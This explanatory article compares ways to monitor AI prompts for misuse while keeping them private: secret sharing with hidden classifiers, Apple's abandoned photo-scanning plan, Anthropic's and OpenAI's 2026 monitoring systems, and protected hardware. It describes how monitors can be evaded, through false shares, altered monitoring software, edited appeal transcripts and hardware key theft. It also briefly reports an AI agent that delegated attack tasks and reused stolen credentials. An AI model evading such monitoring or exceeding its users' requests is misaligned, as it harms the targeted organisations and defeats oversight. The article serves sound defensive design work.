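The account key alone would decrypt every prompt from the account. To prevent this, the software encrypts each copy a second time, using a different key for each prompt. The holders release that key only if the classifier flags the prompt, so the provider can read only the flagged prompts.

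A dishonest user could modify the software to attach false shares that never combine into a key. The holders can avoid this by keeping their own count of flags. They add each hidden verdict to a running total for the account, compare the total with five, and reveal only the result of the comparison. This also hides the number of flags from the provider until the account reaches the limit.

### Apple's photo-scanning plan

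In August 2021, Apple announced a similar system for photos. It would look for known images of child sexual abuse among the pictures people uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage service. The system would reveal nothing about an account until the account had about 30 matches.

Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) explained the safeguards. Child-safety organisations would supply perceptual hashes, fingerprints that stay the same when someone resizes or crops a picture. Apple would use only hashes listed by at least two organisations under different governments, and would disguise the list and build it into the iPhone's operating system. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, Apple originally planned to rely on the American clearinghouse alone, and added the second list and published the limit of 30 after objections.

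*The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021), a post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, explains the cryptography step by step. For each photo, the phone computes the fingerprint and uses the disguised list to derive a one-time key. If the photo is on the list, Apple's server can derive the same key. If it isn't, the key looks random to the server. The phone cannot tell which case applies, so it cannot warn the user.

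The phone also has an account key, which it splits into shares. It encrypts a low-resolution copy of the photo with the account key, then uses the one-time key to encrypt that copy again, along with one share. Apple called the result a safety voucher. Each real match gives the server one share, and with enough shares it can rebuild the account key and decrypt the copies of the matching photos.

To hide the number of matches, the phone would sometimes upload a dummy voucher containing random numbers in place of a share. In an example from Decentralized Thoughts, the server receives 95 apparent matches, 25 real and 70 dummies. It cannot distinguish them, and 25 shares are too few to rebuild the key. Once there are enough real shares, an error-correcting method separates them from the random ones. A phone that breaks the protocol could still defeat the system by uploading too many dummies or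 nonsense in place of vouchers.

Apple tested the fingerprints on 100 million innocent photos and found three false matches. To choose the limit, it assumed a higher rate of one in a million and aimed for less than a one in a trillion chance of wrongly flagging an account. If errors are independent, a limit of 30 matches meets that target even for a library of 5 million photos. Once an account reached the limit, a second fingerprint would check the low-resolution copies, and Apple's reviewers would look at them before closing the account and reporting it.

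In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, fourteen security researchers argued against scanning on people's devices (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They argued that only policy would keep the list of image fingerprints restricted to abuse images. The security engineer Eric Rescorla likewise notes on his blog, Educated Guesswork, that to the system "they're just images". Users cannot check the list because it has to be secret. Someone could even alter an abuse image so that its fingerprint also matches a political photo, and submit it to the organisations that compile the lists.

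Abelson and colleagues also warned that enemies could frame people by sending them harmless-looking pictures that trigger matches. They pointed to Green Dam, a program that China required on new computers from 2009 and advertised as a pornography filter. It also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement, and reported them.

Apple had answers to some of these objections. No single government could add an image, auditors could check how Apple had combined the lists, and a reviewer would notice that a political photo was not child abuse. Apple also promised to refuse any request to look for other material. The critics doubted that Apple could keep this promise under pressure from governments once the system was running on every phone.

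Apple delayed the launch after researchers published attacks on its fingerprints, and dropped the plan in December 2022, according to CNN's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022). In August 2023, Sarah Gardner of the child-safety group Heat Initiative asked Apple to restore the plan. She argued that detection would protect the privacy of the survivors whose abuse the images show, and that the original plan had proved privacy and child safety could coexist.

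In its reply, Apple (2023) said it could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". It repeated its critics' question of how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity or religious persecution. It also said that scanning would create new targets for data thieves, and that other companies' systems had wrongly caught parents sharing ordinary pictures of their babies.

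A similar system for prompts would have a further weakness, because a prompt classifier has to judge new text, while Apple searched for copies of known images. In the research that Scheffler and Mayer surveyed, perceptual hash matching typically had a false alarm rate between one in 100 million and one in 1,000, compared with 1% to 10% for machine learning.

### Other ways to open a prompt

Instead of using a classifier, holders could rebuild selected prompts when a court orders it or an agreed rule allows it. With five holders and T = 2, any three could do this. They would have to keep their shares for perhaps 30 days, which gives thieves more time to collect them.

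In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace drew up principles for police access to phones, which Abelson and colleagues apply to scanning and which are a useful test here. Under them, access should require legal authorisation, leave an auditable record, and work only on the target, with no practical way to turn it into mass surveillance. Having a group of holders rebuild a prompt does well on the first two, because each holder can check the court order and keep its own record. It also avoids a master key, since every prompt has its own random numbers. But the same three holders could rebuild everyone's prompts, and a government with power over all three could order them to. The method also doesn't detect misuse, so investigators need a tip or a flag to know which prompts to request.

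Conditional disclosure of secrets, a method from 1998, can make such approvals harder to misuse. It lets separate parties release a secret only if their inputs meet a condition. Suppose the first of two holders has a key share, 42, that the provider should receive only if both holders have approved the same case. The holders have agreed on two random numbers, a = 20 and b = 11. The first sends a·x + b + 42 and the second sends a·y + b, where x and y are the case numbers they approved.

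If both approved case 5, the provider receives 56 and 14 modulo 97, and the difference is 42. If the second approved case 6 instead, the provider receives 56 and 34, and the difference of 22 reveals nothing about the key share because a is random. The basic method assumes that the provider knows the inputs, here the case numbers, so it works for conditions on approvals or account records but not for conditions on a prompt that must stay secret.

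The check could also run on the user's device, before the software splits the prompt. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (Knodel and Fábrega, 2025) recommends processing on the device wherever possible when encrypted messengers add AI features. To stop users from skipping the check, the holders could demand a zero-knowledge proof that the approved classifier ran on exactly this prompt and did not flag it. The proof would reveal nothing else about the prompt.

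With such a proof, the provider would learn nothing about prompts that pass, and prompts that fail would never leave the device. But every attacker would have a copy of the classifier to test prompts against, and proving that a large classifier ran correctly takes far more computation than running it. Running the classifier on the shares avoids both problems. The classifier and the model use the same shares, so a user can't give one text to the classifier and another to the model.

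| Design | What it opens | Who sees it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden verdict selects answer or refusal | Nothing beyond the reply | The user | Nobody notices repeated attempts |
| Flag for each prompt | One bit | The provider | Most flags are wrong |
| Limit of several flags per account | Flagged prompts | The provider's reviewers | Misses single requests and exposes specialists |
| Rebuilding under a court order | Selected prompts | Investigators | The same holders can rebuild any prompt |
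| Device check with a proof | The fact that a prompt passed | The holders | Attackers can study the classifier |
| Audit of answers | The answers | An authorised reader, such as an employer | Does not cover people who open their own answers |

### The dispute over a built-in exception

Scheffler and Mayer distinguish two kinds of moderation for encrypted services. With full client privacy, only the user learns the result of a check. With partial client privacy, a moderator can see content in a defined class, and everything else stays private. The hidden refusal that Min and colleagues designed provides full client privacy. A system that sends the provider a flag or opens flagged prompts provides only partial client privacy.

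Critics focus on partial privacy because someone has to define the class, and a broad or corrupt definition could expose everything. Some civil society groups do not consider such systems end-to-end encrypted. Scheffler and Mayer accept the category but endorse no particular design, and they are especially worried about designs that disclose content. Mayer had helped design an academic system similar to Apple's and also developed reservations about deploying it. Full privacy reduces the danger but does not remove it, because a small code change can turn a private warning into a report.

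Knodel and Fábrega's standard for AI in encrypted messengers is stricter. No third party may see or use a message, and the system may use the content only to fulfil the user's request. A classifier that checks prompts for the provider would fail this standard even if it never raised a flag, because it uses the prompt for a purpose the user did not ask for.

Defenders can reply that the comparison with messengers is unfair. Apple's critics objected to a new search of people's own devices, while most AI providers already scan every prompt by machine and keep many for weeks. A system that opened 10,090 of 10 million prompts would expose far less, and a limit per account could reduce the number further. This is a good argument for replacing ordinary monitoring with flags from shares. It is weaker for a hospital that has been promised that nobody can read its prompts, or that could run a smaller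 model on its own computers.

Coercion is a problem in both cases. A provider that cannot read prompts can tell a government that it has nothing to hand over. Once the holders run a classifier, the government can ask them to change it, and the change may take almost no work. This would be harder if holders in different countries could veto new versions, though a government that controls access to a large market could pressure all of them.

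When an account's hidden total reaches the limit, the holders could also reveal only that fact, without opening any prompts. The provider could then slow the account down or ask for proof of identity. The toxicologist flagged this way could choose to show the provider the flagged prompts. If the holders still had their shares of those prompts, they could check the submitted text against the shares and reveal only whether it matches, so that a misuser could not appeal with an invented conversation.

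## How do AI companies now combine private prompts with monitoring?

OpenAI and Anthropic introduced systems in 2026 that look for misuse across many requests while keeping their staff from seeing the prompts. Neither company splits prompts into shares. Their models and monitoring software work on readable text, so privacy depends on who stores the text afterwards and who can read it.

### The dispute over 30 days of prompts

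The dispute began on June 9, 2026, when a new rule for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 took effect. The rule required Anthropic, or the cloud company reselling the model, to keep every prompt and answer for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention agreements. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to models that are substantially more capable than earlier ones and riskier if misused. Customers could still use older Claude models without retention.

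Anthropic wanted the records because software can detect some attacks only by comparing requests over time and between accounts. For example, a thief using a hospital's stolen API key looks like the hospital unless the software has a record of how the hospital normally uses the model. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another example, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

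By default, no Anthropic staff could read the records. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation if, for example, the automated systems had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Customers could turn on retention for one workspace (a separately managed part of their account) and keep zero retention everywhere else.

Many businesses still objected, for reasons that better security at Anthropic would not have resolved. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets another vendor store its data has to tell all its customers and update its contracts. Some companies also have strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Their own employees have the training and clearance to review this material, but Anthropic's reviewers do not.

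On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing as an alternative for these customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required records in their own cloud accounts. Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026) objected that this would change who held the mandatory copy but would not eliminate it.

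Anthropic announced the new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. It designed the system with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest American banks. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a retreat after pushback from businesses.

Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Classifiers still checked requests as they arrived, but Anthropic went without the stored records it had called necessary for detecting longer attacks. It presumably judged these customers to be low risk, and it reserved the right to end the arrangement in response to misuse.

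OpenAI began rolling out its system on September 22, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Anthropic opened a public beta of its own system to eligible customers on November 23. The 30-day rule is still the default for Anthropic's strongest models. These include Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list on November 9.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

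Suppose the hospital programmer sends a patient's notes to Fable 5.2 under this system. The model reads and answers the prompt as usual. Anthropic then transfers a record of the exchange, which it calls Sealed Safety Data, to storage that the hospital rents from a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. The hospital can encrypt the record with its own key, decide who can open it, and log every access. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

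Anthropic's monitoring software later scans a rolling window of these records for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users asked for, such as by breaking into an internal database. No Anthropic employee has to review what the software finds.

If the software detects a pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor answers. The hospital's security team can add this alert to the program where they already collect other security alerts. The team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

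When customers buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a version of Google Cloud that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment. This suits a hospital that already trusts Amazon with its records. But it also makes it harder for anyone to connect the parts of an attack that uses Claude partly through Amazon and partly through Anthropic.

Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and moving the data. This is cheap for text. Storing a million exchanges of 40 kilobytes each (40 GB) costs about a dollar a month at two or three cents per gigabyte. The customer probably spends more on staff who investigate alerts, most of which may be false if misuse is rare.

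Customers also lose some features under this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, they cannot submit large batches of requests or use Anthropic's hosted agents. Other features work, but the privacy promise does not cover them. If the programmer sends the patient's file as a PDF inside the request, it is covered, but if she uploads it through the separate Files API, Anthropic stores it until somebody deletes it or it expires.

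The same document has a general exception to zero retention that lets Anthropic keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years. This is hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. A hospital should check its contract to see which rule applies to flagged conversations, which are the ones it would most want to control.

The new system also changes what "zero data retention" means. Under the older arrangement, which Anthropic now calls "Legacy" zero retention, nobody had to store the prompt for monitoring. Now the hospital must keep a copy that the software can read. Someone who sues the hospital could ask a court for that copy, even though Anthropic has nothing to hand over.

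### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's system follows much the same steps. Its models read and answer the prompt, the content goes to storage that the customer controls, and software looks for patterns across related interactions. The main difference is that when the software raises an alert, the customer receives all of it, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. That signal reveals very little about the prompts, but OpenAI can use it to decide whether to restrict the account. Its staff see prompts, even flagged ones, only if the customer shares them in an appeal. Images flagged as possible child abuse are an exception, as they are under OpenAI's ordinary zero retention.

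OpenAI now offers the system in two forms. In the first, "ZDR with Private Safety Processing", customers must set up their own storage. In the second, Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and it excludes them from human review unless the law requires otherwise. When OpenAI previewed storage on its own infrastructure in August, it said customers would control the keys.

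OpenAI reserves the right to deny particular customers zero retention for a model, after telling them in writing, and to keep their content under Private Retention instead.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer | OpenAI |
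| Who controls the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; customer keys are optional | The customer, if it chooses | The customer controls the storage | The customer, according to the August preview |
| What reads the content routinely | Automated monitoring | Automated monitoring | Automated monitoring | Automated monitoring |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer, which reports back | The customer; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer; OpenAI gets category and severity |
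| Who investigates | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer's security team | The customer | The customer |

Both systems are for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, so the same programmer would get none of this protection on a personal account.

### What the provider can still read

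Unlike a single holder of shares, each provider has systems that can read the prompt. Its servers read it once to answer it, and monitoring software reads it again later. Storing the record elsewhere does limit what an intruder can steal. Someone who breaks into the provider's systems for one hour may find a month of prompts under the 30-day rule, but under the newer systems gets only the prompts that pass through during that hour, because the provider has no such archive.

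The exception is an intruder who controls the monitoring software, which has permission to fetch older records. The hospital could notice unusual reads in its access log and withdraw the software's permission to use the key, but by then the intruder might already have copied many records.

The provider's engineers could exploit the same weakness. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the customer's keys, but the company's software must be able to open the records to check them. An engineer who can change that software could make it copy the text elsewhere, so customers have to trust that the software does only what OpenAI describes.

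CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade article, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers it entirely feasible to detect abuse without retaining enterprise data, but hard to verify that a system works this way. Gogia also points out that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information. Share holders who count an account's flags would likewise have to store some information.

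### Would two keys be like two shares?

A provider could go further and encrypt each record twice, once with its own key and once with the customer's, so that opening a record would require both keys. Suppose, in the earlier arithmetic modulo 97, that the record is 42, the provider's key is 30 and the customer's key is 50. The stored number is 42 + 30 + 50 = 122, which is 25 modulo 97. A customer who has the stored number can subtract 50 from it to get 72, but needs the provider's key to recover 42. The customer's 72 and the provider's −30 are in effect additive shares of the record.

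Real encryption uses one short key for a large amount of data, so it would not give the perfect secrecy of additive shares.

Two-key encryption differs from secret sharing when software has to check the record. Holders of shares can run a classifier without combining them. Ordinary encryption doesn't allow this, so the monitoring program has to apply both keys and read the text on one machine. The provider has already seen the prompt, because its model answered it before anyone encrypted the record. There is also nothing to hide from the customer, because its staff wrote the prompt.

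Two keys would still help protect stored records. A thief who broke into the hospital's cloud account could not read them without also breaking into the provider, and a dishonest employee of either organisation could not open them alone. But two keys would not protect the prompt during the computation, as secret sharing does.

### When the customer is the misuser

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the customer is a victim. Suppose the software flags a hospital account for writing code that breaks into databases. The hospital can find out whether the person using the account is a security tester it hired, an employee stealing records, or an outsider with a stolen key. Anthropic's reviewers could see the text but might not be able to tell these apart. The hospital also knows which of its staff are toxicologists, which helps with the specialists who trigger many false flags.

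Relying on the customer's security team to investigate alerts works badly if the customer itself is responsible for the abuse. The team can dismiss the alert, delete the transcripts and report a false alarm. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI at least knows the alert's category and severity, so it can restrict the account without the customer's cooperation. But it would be acting on a flag it cannot check, and a dishonest customer could appeal with an edited conversation.

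To detect some edited evidence, the provider could keep a short cryptographic fingerprint of each exchange, computed from the text and a random number stored with the customer's copy. If the customer later submitted a conversation, the provider could recompute the fingerprint to check whether the text had changed. The random number would stop anyone from identifying short prompts by testing guesses against the fingerprints. At 32 bytes each, a million fingerprints take up 32 MB. Fingerprints would not make a customer produce text it wanted to hide, so the provider would have to treat missing records as a reason to suspend the account.

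Anthropic's system sends flags to the customer first, so it relies heavily on the customer to report back honestly. As another check, the classifier results that Anthropic keeps under its older form of zero retention show when an account repeatedly triggers flags.

OpenAI also has an option called Safety Retention, which lets it withdraw zero retention from a customer for certain models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a dishonest customer time to stop or move to another service. OpenAI also cannot use the option to recover earlier prompts that only the customer stored.

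Both companies reduce the problem by choosing who is eligible. A bank with a long contract and a known address has more to lose than a user with a disposable email account. The fake dating apps that Anthropic found would probably not have qualified. Vetting is less effective when an approved company sells a product built on the model to thousands of others. Anthropic lets some such companies offer zero retention on its Fable models to their own eligible business customers, but these companies may know little more about those users than Anthropic does.

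### Services that run on protected hardware

A customer who doubts what the provider's software does could ask for proof. Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, trusted execution environments and remote attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems that such designs still have to solve.

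Remote attestation is how a protected processor proves which program it runs. When the program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a published list. If both checks pass, the device encrypts the prompt so that only that program can open it. The machine's operator sees encrypted data going in and out.

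In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the phone encrypts each request for particular servers, so the load balancer that passes it on cannot read it. Apple publishes the servers' software, which has no general-purpose logging tool that could record users' requests by accident. The servers delete each request after answering it.

Apple also tries to prevent anyone from connecting a request to a person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and the phone gains access to the service with a single-use credential that does not identify its owner. The requests that reach Apple's servers are not supposed to reveal which account sent them, or whether two came from the same phone. These measures remove much of the metadata that a provider could still use under threshold secret sharing.

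Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025 for WhatsApp AI features such as summaries of unread messages, has a similar design. The phone first obtains an anonymous credential that shows it is running a genuine copy of WhatsApp. It then connects through an outside relay to a protected server, which does not keep the messages. The credential helps block automated programs that impersonate WhatsApp, but it gives Meta no record of what a particular person asked.

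Such services can still check each request. The model can refuse, and the protected program can include a classifier that blocks the answer or sends out a flag. Because the operator publishes the program, outsiders can see whether it contains a classifier and what information leaves the protected area. But if the operator keeps the classifier's weights secret from attackers, outsiders may not learn what it looks for.

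To compare requests over time, the design would have to change so that the protected program could link requests from the same account and store an encrypted history between them. This is possible, and it would be much faster than doing the same comparison on shares. But it would remove two of the protections that Apple and Meta built in, because requests could no longer be anonymous and the servers would have to keep data between requests.

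These companies can accept weaker monitoring partly because their products, such as a tool that summarises a family's messages, are less useful to an attacker than an agent that can write and run code for days. If a provider put its strongest model behind the same protections, it could no longer find the repeated attempts and scattered tasks that Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule to detect.

### Attacks on the hardware

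Protected hardware keeps out an operator who has only software access, but it is weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data that passed through.

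The processors always encrypted the same value at the same memory address in the same way. This let the researchers recognise repeated values, much as a holder could if the user's software reused a random number for every token. They used the repeats to recover secret keys, including one that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with an attestation key can forge the proof that a machine is protected. A user's device would then encrypt the prompt for a machine that the attacker can read.

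Researchers published two related attacks on an older type of memory at around the same time. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, generally don't promise protection against attacks that need physical access. This is a problem for AI services, because the company that the hardware is supposed to stop from seeing the data often owns the building where the machines are.

Operators can make such attacks harder. Apple inspects its servers before using them, and its anonymous routing is meant to stop attackers from directing a chosen person's requests to a server they control. Someone who tampered with one server would get a random selection of prompts. These measures protect individuals better than they protect users as a group, and they depend on guards and inspections rather than on cryptography. Now that Apple has extended its system to Google's data centres, Google is responsible for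 some of that physical security.

With threshold secret sharing, someone who reads the memory of one holder's machine learns only that holder's shares. The hospital could combine the two methods by asking several companies to run their parts of the computation on protected hardware from different manufacturers. An attacker would then have to defeat the protection at more than T of the companies, but the service would be as slow as any other that runs on shares.

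The table compares the options from the hospital's point of view. The two rows on secret sharing assume that the provider is one of the holders and that the user's software hides both the prompt and the answer.

| Arrangement | Whom the hospital must trust | What breaks the promise | Main cost | Monitoring that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention | The provider's software, reviewers and security | A break-in or a dishonest reviewer; a court can also demand the records | A month of prompts in someone else's hands | Automated checks within and across requests, and human review |
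| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The provider's software and the hospital's own storage | Altered monitoring software, or a break-in at either organisation | Storage, investigators and some lost features | Automated checks within and across requests; the hospital investigates |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The same | The same | Storage and investigators | The same, and the provider learns the category and severity |
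| Protected hardware with anonymous requests | The chip maker, the published program and whoever can open the machines | A hardware attack or a flaw in the program | Special hardware and a modest slowdown | Refusals and checks on single requests |
| Threshold secret sharing | That no more than T holders will collude | T + 1 holders pooling their shares | Several operators, and at least fifty times slower | Refusals, account checks and metadata |
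| Threshold secret sharing with a hidden classifier | The same, and whoever approves the classifier | The same, or a change to the classifier | Slightly slower still | The same, plus flags that reveal little else about the prompt |
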